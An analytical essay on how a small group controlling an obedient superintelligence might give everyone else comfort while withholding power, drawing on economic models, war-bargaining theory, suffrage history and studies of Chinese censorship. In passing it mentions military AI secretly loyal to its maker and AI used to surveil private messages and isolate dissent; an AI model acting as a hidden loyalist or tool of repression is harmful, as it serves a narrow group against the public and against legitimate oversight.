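# Comfortable but powerless: security fears and how a group controlling superintelligence might treat everyone else

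## The situation: a few people control superintelligence and everyone else depends on them

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every task, from scientific research to military planning. Writers on AI safety have mostly worried about a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control. The possibility that it obeys a small group of people gets less attention. That group might be the executives of one company, a circle of government officials, or a committee drawn from both. In this report, the members of the group are called controllers, and everyone else, including most of today's rich and powerful, is an outsider with no say over the strongest AI. The controllers would have to decide how to treat some eight billion outsiders whose work they no longer need.

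This situation assumes that the AI really does what its operators want and that a handful of people end up controlling it. If the AI only appears to do what they want, the controllers are as exposed as anyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways control could become this concentrated. Military AI might obey one official personally, or be secretly loyal to the company that built it. One firm or country might grow so fast that it dwarfs all the others. The public might understand too little of what is happening to organise against it. Hadshar also lists reasons why none of this may happen. AI progress could level off before anyone gains a lasting lead, regulators could spread the gains, and would-be rulers could hold back for fear that the AI would turn on them. She thinks the outcome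 is likely enough to be very worrying but far from guaranteed. The question of how controllers would treat outsiders arises only if it does happen.

### Why outsiders lose their bargaining power

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on other people today, but will no longer need them once AI that follows the dictator's commands can perform the key functions of the state.

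Whoever runs a large undertaking has to keep many workers at least half willing, because any of them can quit, leak or strike. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can confiscate, since a government can lock up a worker but can't seize the work. If AI does the same job better and for less, the employer loses nothing when workers strike.

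Soldiers and officials have a different kind of veto. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a civil servant can delay an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. Hadshar worries that a head of state might replace such people with AI systems loyal to him personally. Nobody in the chain of command would then be left to refuse, and she doubts that people with human weapons could make any difference against a fully automated army.

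In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use a simple model in which output requires physical capital (machines, including computers and robots) and cognitive work by humans, AI or both. As long as AI needs a human user, human work keeps a stable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task alone, labour's share falls steeply and a growing share of income goes to the owners of the machines. This matters because ownership is very unequal. Each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and pass it to heirs. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, the figure for the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for ownership of public shares.

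Governments would also have less reason to look after their citizens if nearly all revenue came from AI companies. Healthy, educated citizens work better, pay more tax and rebel less, so today even a cynical government benefits from looking after them. Hadshar compares this with oil states. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, or because oil supplies only 30% of its revenue. If the second explanation is right, even strong institutions might not protect a country that gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

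Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, reasonably objects that pensioners and the unemployed produce little, yet democracies still let them vote, perhaps because people have come to believe that everyone deserves a say. Hadshar agrees that such beliefs have some effect but doesn't want to rely on them, partly because only a minority of the world lives in democracies, and partly because beliefs could change quickly when AI writes much of what people read. She also allows that workers' leverage may not decline smoothly. If office work is automated first and manual work stays hard to automate, ordinary workers could gain leverage for a while before losing it, and could use that time to strengthen their institutions.

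The pensioner example shows that people without economic leverage can keep their rights as long as others with leverage, or the habits of a working democracy, protect them. We can infer much less from it about a society where almost no one has that leverage.

### The cheap-kindness argument

Outsiders could still be well provided for. The main reason for optimism is the cheap-kindness argument, which holds that controllers with even slight goodwill will provide for everyone else because doing so takes a negligible share of what they own. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Rob Wiblin suggests that 1% of world output, spread fairly evenly, might let everyone live in luxury. Shulman's version requires no new generosity, because governments already redistribute a sizeable part of national output, around half in some places. If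 output rises a hundredfold or a thousandfold and that share stays the same, people end up hundreds of times richer on average.

The half-joking essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes the boldest claim. It argues that even if a few oligarchs capture everything, the reader will at worst own a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

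A more sober sum takes American billionaires as a stand-in for the controllers and supposes that they spend 1% of their wealth on foreigners. After about 16 doublings of that wealth, roughly 70,000-fold growth, the 1% would pay for $500,000 for every person on Earth. The steps are easy to retrace:

1. Fortune (2026) puts the world's population at more than 8 billion. Eight billion gifts of $500,000 come to $4 quadrillion, or $4 × 10¹⁵.
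2. If $4 quadrillion is to be 1% of the donors' wealth, they must own $400 quadrillion.
3. American billionaires owned $6.7 trillion at the end of 2024, by the count of the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank. Dividing $400 quadrillion by $6.7 trillion gives about 60,000.
4. Sixteen doublings multiply a fortune by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which is enough. Rounded up, that is the 70,000.

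The starting point has since risen. ABC News' *The number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026) reports the Swiss bank UBS's latest figures, which put billionaire wealth at $19.7 trillion worldwide, with about 44% of it in the United States. US billionaires therefore hold about $8.7 trillion, and the growth still needed drops to about 46,000-fold, or 15.5 doublings. The argument depends entirely on that growth, because one per cent of $8.7 trillion, shared among everyone alive today, would come to only about $11 each.

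An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so 15.5 doublings would take some 360 years. Billionaire wealth rose by nearly a quarter this year, and if that somehow continued, 15.5 doublings would take about half a century. The Shulman interview treats a machine economy that copies itself every few months as a realistic prospect. At one doubling every four months, reaching the half-million would take a little over five years.

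The donors' generosity hardly matters by comparison. If they gave 0.1% instead of 1%, the sum would need only 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size, which would take about a year in the fast case. The argument's real strength is that stinginess would only delay outsiders' gains, and the donors would have to be almost completely indifferent to leave them poor.

Other assumptions matter more. The wealth has to buy things people need. If share prices rise 46,000-fold while the number of houses stays the same, half a million dollars will mostly push up rents. The growth also has to be physically possible. Shulman estimates that humanity uses about 10¹³ watts, that about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and that machines might harvest 5% to 10% of that sunlight. Energy use on Earth could then grow one or two thousandfold. Growth of 46,000-fold would require either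 getting some 20 to 50 times as much value from each unit of energy as we do now, or moving industry into space, where Shulman estimates the available energy is around 2 billion times Earth's share. Neither seems absurd for a superintelligence, but both make the five-year timetable less plausible.

The essay *On Owning Galaxies* criticizes the assumption that property rights will survive superintelligence, and regards talk of trading AI shares for moons as a failure of imagination. The objection applies more strongly to outsiders' property than to the controllers', because controllers with an obedient AI can enforce their own claims, while an outsider's half-million is safe only as long as the controllers choose to respect it.

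The calculation also holds only if somebody decides to give. Hadshar observes that rich countries today let people in poor ones starve, although preventing it would cost them fairly little. She still expects some redistribution by default. Shulman expects it in democracies, where he thinks voters would demand more of it than they do now, but he is much less sure about dictatorships. It is also unclear whether goodwill would last for generations among people who answer to nobody.

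### Comfort without power

Everything the cheap-kindness argument promises is a form of comfort: income, housing, health care, safety, entertainment, a pleasant daily life. Power is the ability to affect what happens against the controllers' wishes. Comfort usually comes with some power, since a person with savings and a secure home is harder to coerce. But the calculation above shows that everyone can be comfortable and still have far less power than the donors. If all eight billion recipients pooled their gifts and acted together, they would have $4 quadrillion, while the donors would still have $396 quadrillion, or 99 times as much.

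Controllers who wanted to keep everyone else dependent could provide comfort freely while withholding strong AI, weapons, productive capital, the means to organise, and votes that could remove or overrule them. Strong AI would be the most important to withhold, because an outsider with a comparable system could plan, invent and fight on roughly equal terms. Productive capital, such as data centres, power stations and robot factories, matters because whoever owns it can build more of everything else. Organisation matters because millions of discontented people have very little power if they can't find each other, agree on a plan and trust that the rest will turn up.

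A monthly payment that buys food and holidays provides comfort, but it also gives people power if they may spend it on computing capacity or on shares in the company that runs the AI. Growiec and colleagues compare a universal basic income, which pays everyone a regular sum, with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the machines themselves. They find that either could reduce inequality lastingly, provided that the basic income is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. The two policies are near substitutes for lowering inequality, but they differ for the controllers, who could stop a payment next month but would find it harder to take back a genuine ownership stake. A group that feared for its safety if outsiders gained power would clearly prefer the basic income.

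People often describe lasting comfort without power as a gilded cage. Hadshar imagines such a society as "some kind of enlightened welfare state", whose people live on handouts and want for nothing material. It need not look like a dictatorship. In her sketch of the United States, elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, with the help of AI systems biased towards the technology companies' interests. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, which she calls "material sops". Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people read and believe. In Qureshi's summary of the conversation, law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes could all formally remain but stop having much effect.

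Hadshar thinks such a future would be much less good than one with proper representation and good collective decision-making. She argues that people who live on handouts are less safe than people who can strike, because they have only the state's good intentions to rely on. Her other arguments would hold even if the handouts never stopped. Most people would have no part in decisions that shape their lives, which many philosophers consider an injustice in itself. A narrow group would impose its own values on the future, and with few dissenters to argue with, it might never discover its mistakes. She is tentative about the last point, since rulers who cared about getting things right might reflect more than a divided world would. She also describes these arguments as more brittle than the intuition that nobody should hand the future to a few people.

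According to a footnote in her profile, not everyone will agree, because some people value political power only as a protection against tyranny. They would have no complaint about a benevolent dictator who could permanently guarantee high welfare. This defense of the gilded cage rests on three large assumptions that still need to be examined. The first is that controllers would choose to be kind when kindness takes few resources and sharing power is dangerous. The second is that the arrangement would last through changes of heart among the controllers and attempts by outsiders to get free. The third is that high welfare is all there is to a good life.

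## Why controllers might give comfort and refuse power

Controllers would have more resources than they could use, so they could easily make everyone else comfortable. Sharing power could lead to them losing their position, and economic growth would not make that loss any smaller. A group could therefore sincerely care about everyone else and still refuse them any say. We can roughly estimate how much goodwill it would take to overcome that refusal.

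### An illustrative model

Suppose the controllers value keeping control at 1. They value a comfortable life for all outsiders at *a*, and providing it costs them *c*. Giving outsiders power as well would make outsiders' lives better by a fraction *b*, which is worth *ab* to the controllers, but it would also raise the controllers' chance of losing control by *d*. Since losing control costs 1, an extra chance *d* of losing it costs *d* on average. Controllers who simply compare average gains and losses then follow two rules:

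- They provide comfort if *a* > *c*.
- They refuse power if *d* > *ab*.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only an illustration. Let *a* be 0.01, which means that the controllers care about the welfare of the other eight billion people a hundredth as much as about their own rule. Let *c* be 0.000001 and *b* be 0.2. Comfort is then worth 10,000 times what the controllers give up to provide it, so they provide it without much thought. Power for the outsiders is worth only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the controllers, so they refuse it once they believe it adds more than 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500, to their chance of losing control.

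The controllers' goodwill could fall almost 10,000-fold before comfort stopped being worth providing. But for them to accept a 10% risk to give outsiders power, their goodwill, *a*, would have to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, which means caring about everyone else half as much as about their own rule.

How controllers expect to be treated after losing power matters just as much. If they could expect to keep a fortune and live in safety, losing control might be only a tenth as bad for them, and they would tolerate up to a 2% risk of it. A ruler who expects prison or death has a strong reason to keep power.

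How long the group expects to rule also matters. Suppose it expects to rule for a thousand years and values each year equally. A steady extra risk of 1 in 250,000 a year is enough for it to refuse. That risk adds up to about 0.4% over the whole period. If the group lost power, this would happen halfway through on average, so it would lose about half of what it values.

The model leaves out controllers who think it is wrong to rule over others. They might place no value on control, or even a negative value, and give it up without getting anything in return. The model also treats the controllers as a single mind and assumes they grant power either completely or not at all.

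### How fear could undo the kindness

Outsiders without power might still be dangerous. They could, for example, sabotage a data centre or win over a member of the group. If this remaining risk exceeds about 1%, it outweighs the 0.01 that the controllers gain from outsiders' comfortable lives. Controllers who would otherwise happily keep everyone comfortable would then prefer to kill the outsiders or let them die out.

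| Assumption | Controllers refuse power if it adds a risk above | Controllers prefer to be rid of contained outsiders if they pose a risk above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2% | 1% |
| Losing control costs a tenth as much | 2% | 10% |
| Goodwill is ten times stronger | 2% | 10% |
| Goodwill is ten times weaker | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Power would double the value of outsiders' lives | 1% | 1% |

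Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a similar choice that states face. A country can pay to deter an enemy forever, or it can fight once and, if it wins, stop paying. In his model, if attacking brings no special advantage and both states are patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever war would cost less than the two sides' continual spending on defence. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered attacking the Soviet Union before it acquired a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work, but he worried about having to pay for it indefinitely, which he thought "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

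The United States never launched that war, and there are good reasons to think controllers would hesitate too. Most people object to killing far more strongly than they value the lives of distant strangers. If the controllers counted the killing itself as a loss of 0.05, they would tolerate a risk of about 6% before preferring to kill. The attempt could also fail, because people about to die have nothing to lose by fighting and some controllers might refuse to take part. Tighter containment would usually be the easier remedy, as long as policing outsiders took few resources. Mass killing therefore looks likely mainly where goodwill is very weak or outsiders are very hard to contain.

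Being harmless protects outsiders if the controllers care about them a little. A resistance movement that raised the controllers' risk from 0.5% to 2%, with no realistic chance of winning, could leave everyone worse off than no resistance. But if the controllers stopped caring, outsiders who had given up every means of resistance would have nothing to fall back on.

### Why outsiders' promises would not help

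Outsiders could promise never to use their new power against the controllers, and they might mean it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains why such promises can fail even between honest parties. He asks why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself not to use power it will gain later.

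Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Fear of retaliation often keeps people honest when they deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't protect the gunslingers, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Controllers would be in much the same position if they could never regain control of a superintelligence after losing it.

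In Fearon's account of preventive war, one state expects to become stronger, and both sides' motives are open and never change. Once the state is stronger, it will demand more, and its rival will have to accept terms that it would reject today. The rival therefore attacks while it still has the advantage. It may do so even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because the peace it would have to accept is bad enough. Controllers could likewise have a reason to refuse others power without fearing a violent uprising. They could fear a peaceful negotiation ten years from now, in which outsiders with strong AI of their own ask for half of everything and the controllers have to agree.

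The stronger side attacks only if the shift in power is large relative to the damage that fighting would do. In Powell's version, fighting destroys a share *w* of what is at stake, and the weaker side's chance of winning is about to rise by *s*. If both sides are patient, the stronger one attacks when *s*(1 − *w*) > *w*. If war would destroy 10% of the stakes, it attacks over a shift of more than about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy only 1%, a shift of just over one point is enough. Controllers who could defeat unarmed people with almost no losses of their own would be close to the second case. The states in this model can't stop a rival's economy from growing, but controllers could prevent the shift just by keeping their AI to themselves.

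Finland faced a decision of this kind in 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they did not trust Stalin to stop there, since holding the islands would let him press them for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Strong AI would be even harder to hand over, because its owner could use it to design weapons, earn money and build better AI.

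Sharing power slowly might avoid the problem. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which one state gives up territory bit by bit and never fights, because each small concession changes the balance too little to be worth a war. But controllers could see at the outset that a series of small concessions might leave them with very little, without any moment at which it made sense to resist, and nobody could force them to make the first one. War also returns in the model when a single concession shifts the balance a lot, as giving up a mountain pass might. Sharing strong AI may also be a concession of this kind, if even a modest system can help its owner build a much better one.

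A sheriff would help the gunslingers, and a superintelligence could conceivably do that job for humans. The controllers and outsiders might entrust their agreement to an AI that neither could override, and that guaranteed outsiders their share and the controllers their safety. But the controllers would have to give up the final say over their AI, which is what they are afraid of losing. They could instead hand out AI systems that refuse any order to act against the controllers. Outsiders would then have excellent tools but still couldn't do anything the controllers firmly opposed, so they would have gained comfort and hardly any power.

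### Why past elites extended the vote

Powerful groups have nevertheless shared power. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) ask why Britain's elite allowed democracy when it held power and its interests seemed so opposed to those of the people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite did so because it feared revolution and could not make its promises believable.

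Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority that is organised enough to revolt only in some periods. When revolt threatens, the elite can offer money or the vote. Payments cost the elite less, but the poor know they will stop once the threat passes. The vote solves this problem because the poor majority then sets taxes itself.

The elite in this model is more likely to extend the vote when the poor can rarely revolt. If the poor get a chance only once in a generation, they can't trust promises of future payments, and only the vote will satisfy them. If the threat of revolt is almost constant, the elite has to keep paying, so the poor can trust the payments and don't need the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, introduced a welfare state without real democracy, while Britain and France, with weaker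 labour movements, extended the vote. If there is never a threat of revolt, the elite in the model gives neither money nor votes.

The British record fits fairly well. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need for it and was largely hostile. A sharp economic downturn followed, and in July 1866 there were riots in Hyde Park. The reform of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Enlightenment ideas had circulated throughout this period, so they can't easily explain why Parliament acted when it did.

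Acemoglu and Robinson credit women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing social values rather than fear, because the suffragettes organised unrest but never seriously threatened a revolution. They argue that values could decide the matter because women's votes didn't greatly affect redistribution from rich to poor. In the model above, *d* was small, so ordinary goodwill was enough. Goodwill might also lead controllers to share power where doing so didn't threaten their own position. They would need much more of it to grant a vote that could remove them or open their AI to others.

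*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to an economy in which machines replace workers. In its model, a revolt succeeds if enough workers join, and workers are readier to join when wages are low and there is a lot of capital income to seize. The rulers act purely for the owners of capital, but if they can only slow automation, fear of revolt leads them to hold it at the level that maximises total wages.

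That changes once the rulers can use force. They can also prevent revolt by redistributing income, but they have to give away more as the economy automates, and in the main case the tax rate approaches 50%. Repression costs a fixed share of output regardless of automation, so a growing economy ends up with repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. The 2000 model assumed that nobody could take the vote back once people had it. Acemoglu and colleagues drop that assumption and find that owners of capital become more willing to support a coup against democracy as capital accumulates. They add that AI surveillance could make repression even cheaper.

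The rulers in both models have no goodwill. If revolt were hopeless, they would have no reason to pay for welfare, extend the vote or spend anything on repression. With a little goodwill, they would provide welfare because it is so cheap, but they still wouldn't extend the vote. Workers in Bismarck's Germany also received welfare instead of real democracy, but their rulers had reason to fear them and their employers needed their labour, neither of which would be true of people kept comfortable but powerless by a group controlling superintelligence.

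The theory may still be useful for the period before control becomes secure. Most people have some leverage today and might lose it as AI takes over their work. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, people whose leverage is temporary should insist on something that will last rather than settle for payments. It is much less obvious what would last. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* argues that parties, civil society and the rule of law depend on the underlying distribution of power. People who won new voting rights while soldiers were still human might find those rights meant little against an automated army. They would do better to bargain for a share of control over the AI itself while they still had leverage.

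### Three fears and who shares them

The controllers have three security fears: that outsiders could overthrow them, that someone could build a rival AI, and that someone could use strong AI to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders have very different reasons to care about each of these threats.

The controllers' fear of being overthrown is mostly self-serving. Outsiders might share it to the extent that they dread a civil war or worse rulers. But if voters could remove the controllers peacefully, hardly anyone else would be worse off.

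If a rival AI obeyed a different group of people, it would end the controllers' monopoly. Many outsiders might welcome that, though less so if the two groups went to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that one might well attack before another can finish building superintelligence, largely because neither could bind itself to a deal. Two groups inside one country could face the same problem. If the rival AI obeyed nobody, outsiders would be in as much danger as the controllers.

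Outsiders have the strongest reason to share the fear of catastrophic misuse. An engineered pandemic would kill them too, probably before it killed people with private shelters and the best medical AI. If wide access to strong AI is dangerous, many outsiders would choose to restrict it themselves.

Outsiders would probably accept more risk than the controllers, though. Suppose an outsider values a comfortable life at 1 and a comfortable life with power at 1.2, and that a catastrophe would reduce either to zero. Accepting a risk *d* of catastrophe in exchange for power makes sense as long as 1.2 × (1 − *d*) is greater than 1, which holds up to a risk of about 17%. The controllers in the earlier example refuse at 0.2%. Hardly anyone would gamble with all human lives at odds of one in six, and a person who cared about future generations would set a far lower limit. But even an outsider who refused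 to go above 2% would accept ten times as much risk as the controllers. If the risk fell between the two limits, controllers who refused to share power and claimed to be protecting everyone would be overruling the outsiders' own choice.

The controllers' other decisions would give outsiders some evidence about their motives. Fear of engineered diseases is a good reason to guard laboratories and the most capable AI models, but a poor reason to close newspapers or cancel elections, unless the controllers have grounds to think that voters would remove the safeguards. A group that was sincerely worried about misuse should also worry about its own members and accept inspections that it did not control. If it exempted itself, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it feared being overthrown more than it feared misuse. The controllers themselves might not know which fear motivated them, since it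 is easy to believe in a danger that gives you a reason to stay in charge.

### Whether secure controllers could afford to share

Past rulers often treated people harshly because they feared rivals and rebels. Controllers with a loyal superintelligence would have much less to fear. If they were so secure that sharing power added nothing to their risk, *d* would be zero, and any goodwill at all would be enough for them to share power.

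But the controllers might be secure only because nobody else has power. In the model, *d* is the risk that sharing would add, and the controllers can infer little about it from how safe they are today. A king whose subjects have no weapons can be safe and still be right that arming them would make him less safe.

How much sharing power would threaten the controllers depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier. Fearon shows that as the advantage of attacking first grows, there are fewer peaceful agreements that both sides would have an interest in keeping. Powell gives a condition under which none remain. Suppose a side's chance of winning rises by *f* if it attacks first and falls by *f* if the other side does. If war destroys a share *w* of the stakes and both sides are patient, no agreement holds once 2*f*(1 − *w*) > *w*. If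 war would destroy 10% of the stakes, any advantage above about 5.6 percentage points rules out a stable peace.

If attackers have even this modest advantage, controllers would take a serious risk by letting anyone else have AI as strong as their own. If defenders have the advantage, controllers could lose their monopoly and still keep their homes, their fortunes and control over their own affairs. They would be less likely to be attacked, and they would lose less if they were defeated. Controllers who wanted to share power safely might therefore use their superintelligence to develop defensive technology first. If they never tried, outsiders would have some reason to doubt that they meant to share power.

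Controllers could also share only some kinds of power. Outsiders might run their own towns, schools and courts while the controllers kept the strongest AI and the army. This would make a real difference to people's lives and add little to the controllers' risk. But local self-government would last only as long as the controllers chose to respect it. To guarantee it, they would have to accept a limit that they could not remove later, which would put them at some risk. If they behaved as in the first example, someone would have to convince them that this risk was below one in 500. Nobody has ever shared control of a superintelligence, so there would be no record to base an estimate on.

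## Withholding weapons, organisation, capital and votes

Controllers who wanted to give outsiders comfort without power would have to withhold weapons, organisation, capital and votes as well as strong AI. Losing some of these would reduce outsiders' comfort much more than losing others. Most people could live happily without a rifle, but would find it much harder to live happily without clubs, unions, congregations and group chats, where people also discover that others share their grievances.

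### Weapons

Rifles would hardly threaten people who control a superintelligence. They could live behind automated defences, and machines could find and disarm an attacker long before he came close. The controllers would have more reason to worry about weapons that let a few people kill millions, such as an engineered virus, and about attacks on the power lines and cooling plants that keep their AI running.

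The controllers could confiscate guns and explosives without reducing anyone's income, and many people would feel safer. Hunters and sport shooters would lose a pastime, and people who keep a gun because they distrust the police would lose some peace of mind. Ordinary goods that can also serve as weapons are harder to deal with. Farmers need fertiliser, photographers fly drones, and a machine that could make any medicine at home could probably make poisons too. The controllers might allow such goods but have AI monitor their use, so outsiders would keep most of the benefit but lose some privacy.

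Hadshar doubts that human weapons could make a difference against an automated army. That is reasonable if the aim is to win, but people with no chance of winning can still benefit from making oppression more expensive. Suppose the controllers could save $1 billion by building a data centre in an inhabited valley instead of a desert. If the residents could do more than $1 billion of damage while resisting eviction, even controllers who cared nothing about them would build in the desert. But no damage the residents could plausibly do would deter the controllers if the residents were hiding a rival AI.

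The model above gives a rough idea of how little resistance might be enough to make the controllers keep outsiders comfortable. Doing so took a millionth of the value they placed on their rule. Suppose they had no goodwill, but outsiders would riot only if they were miserable. The controllers would still gain by keeping them comfortable if riots added more than one in a million to their risk of losing power. To force the controllers to share power, outsiders would need weapons far more dangerous than riots, and the controllers would then have a strong reason to seize those weapons before anyone could use them.

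Weapons could also backfire by making frightened controllers more willing to kill. Being armed protects people from the controllers only if it deters them from attacking more than it frightens them into attacking.

An AI-run army would make every kind of resistance less effective. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses only machines, and a superintelligence could probably replace those cheaply. The largest remaining risk to the controllers might be a quarrel among themselves, since some might not be willing to watch a massacre. An unarmed crowd could force them to decide whether to allow one just as effectively as an armed crowd could, if it could gather and people could see what happened to it.

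### Organisation

Besides holding mass protests, organised outsiders could pool money for a rival AI, sabotage many sites on the same day, or back one member of the controlling group against the others.

Autocrats have long faced a version of this problem. In *Development and Democracy*, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) argue that economic growth often fails to bring democracy because rulers have learned to ration coordination goods, which they define as public goods that strongly affect political opponents' ability to coordinate but have relatively little effect on growth. They name four kinds: political rights such as free speech and peaceful assembly, wider human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, a free press, and accessible higher education. Rulers have less reason to restrict transport, health care and primary schooling, because doing so damages the economy and angers the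 public.

The two political scientists studied about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999 and found that autocrats withheld coordination goods much more consistently than other public goods. The more a government suppressed coordination goods, the longer democracy took to follow economic growth. Providing ordinary public goods either helped a regime survive or made no difference. Fidel Castro, they note, risked nothing politically by improving Cuban health care. But a free press and civil liberties cut an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20%. They also found that countries could sustain substantial growth while suppressing coordination goods, except at the highest levels of income.

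The estimated effect on regime survival is very large. Suppose a regime has a 95% chance of surviving each year, which gives it a 60% chance of lasting a decade. If the reduction is proportional, its yearly chance falls to between 76% and 81%, and its chance of lasting a decade falls to between 6% and 12%. Some of this correlation probably reflects reverse causation, since a government that is already weakening may be unable to keep newspapers closed. The essay, written for a general audience, gives no tables or statistical methods, so readers can't check how it dealt with that possibility. Bueno de Mesquita also has a related theory that links public spending to the number of supporters a ruler needs. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) re-estimated that theory's main results with a corrected method, and the most important ones did not hold up. This doesn't refute the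 work on coordination goods, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

Autocrats today also have to be careful about restricting freedoms, because businesses need many of the same ones that opponents do. Siegle, Weinstein and Halperin argue in *Foreign Affairs* that democracies consistently outperform autocracies in the developing world, so political restrictions may well make people poorer. Controllers with a superintelligence wouldn't need outsiders' businesses or graduates, so they could restrict travel, communication and study as much as they liked without becoming poorer. Their only reason to stop would be concern for outsiders' comfort.

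### What Chinese censors delete

Some of the most detailed evidence on how a government restricts organisation comes from Chinese social media. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether the censors were trying to remove criticism of the state or to stop people from acting together outside the government's control, whatever those people thought of the government.

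In the first half of 2011 the researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 websites before the censors could remove them, then went back repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected 3.67 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

Censors removed about 13% of posts. They removed 24% of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive, but also 16% to 17% on the rest, so sensitivity explained surprisingly little about what was removed. The researchers then identified 87 sudden surges of discussion and traced each one to a real event. When the event involved protests, crowds, known organisers, or the kind of nationalism that had led to protests before, the share of posts deleted during the surge was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. When the surge was about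 government policy or other news, the share was slightly lower than at other times. In the events they studied most closely, censors deleted about 80% of posts when the event could lead to collective action and about 10% when it could not. Censors were no less likely to delete posts that praised the government than posts that attacked it.

One blogger called a city government "shameless with greed", and the post stayed up. Censors deleted a post that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's policy on housing demolition. They also deleted apolitical rumours that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had set off a rush to the shops. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, which they always deleted heavily.

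Many websites also use automatic filters that hold back posts before anyone can read them, so the 2011 data could not include those posts. The same researchers, King, Pan and Roberts, therefore ran an experiment, which they describe in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts in three rounds between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote every post by hand. The researchers randomly varied which events each account wrote about and whether its posts supported or criticised the government.

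Writing about a collective-action event made a post 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored, depending on the event. Criticising the government made no consistent difference. Filters held back 40% of all submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, but the filters were too crude to explain the pattern, and human censors had to correct their mistakes. The experiment makes the causal claim much stronger, though it covers only four collective-action events over a few months. Neither study measures how many posts people were too frightened to write.

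Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, noticed that many of the 2011 posts coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked for criticism of its proposals. Tolerating criticism it had asked for shows less about the state's attitude to criticism in general. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied leaked documents from a social media company and found that its decisions to report users to the government often depended more on who was posting than on what they wrote. The state allowed open debate but tried to limit the reach of influential people outside the Party. That fits a fear of organisation quite well, since movements need leaders. Tolerance may also have shrunk since 2013. Zhang, Pu and Fang (2025), in *'I Am Patriotic, but. . .'*, describe Chinese social media as increasingly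 intolerant and find that users make patriotic statements before criticising anything.

Deleting calls to action is also not enough to stop protests from spreading. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) used 13.2 billion posts on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, to measure how closely it connected cities, then compared how protests spread before and after Weibo existed. In a random sample of 1,000 posts about protests, only 15 called for action and two gave a time and place. Yet Weibo raised the chance that a protest in one city would lead to another elsewhere within two days, by an amount equal to 34% of the average chance of a protest. They estimate that the largest wave of protests in 2013 would have reached cities with 6% of China's population without Weibo, and nearly 15% with it.

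Widely circulated posts mostly described what had caused a protest and how angry people were. That may have been enough to convince readers elsewhere that it was a good time to protest too. The government could censor such posts, but it would then lose information about corrupt officials and unpopular policies. Qin and colleagues think that an autocracy can't avoid this trade-off.

Controllers with a superintelligence might be able to stay well informed about outsiders' complaints while keeping outsiders isolated from one another. An AI assistant could listen to each complaint in private, pass it on and fix the problem, without letting the person know that a million others had made the same complaint. AI could also read private messages, which Chinese strikers use to arrange their meetings, and judge each conversation individually instead of searching for keywords.

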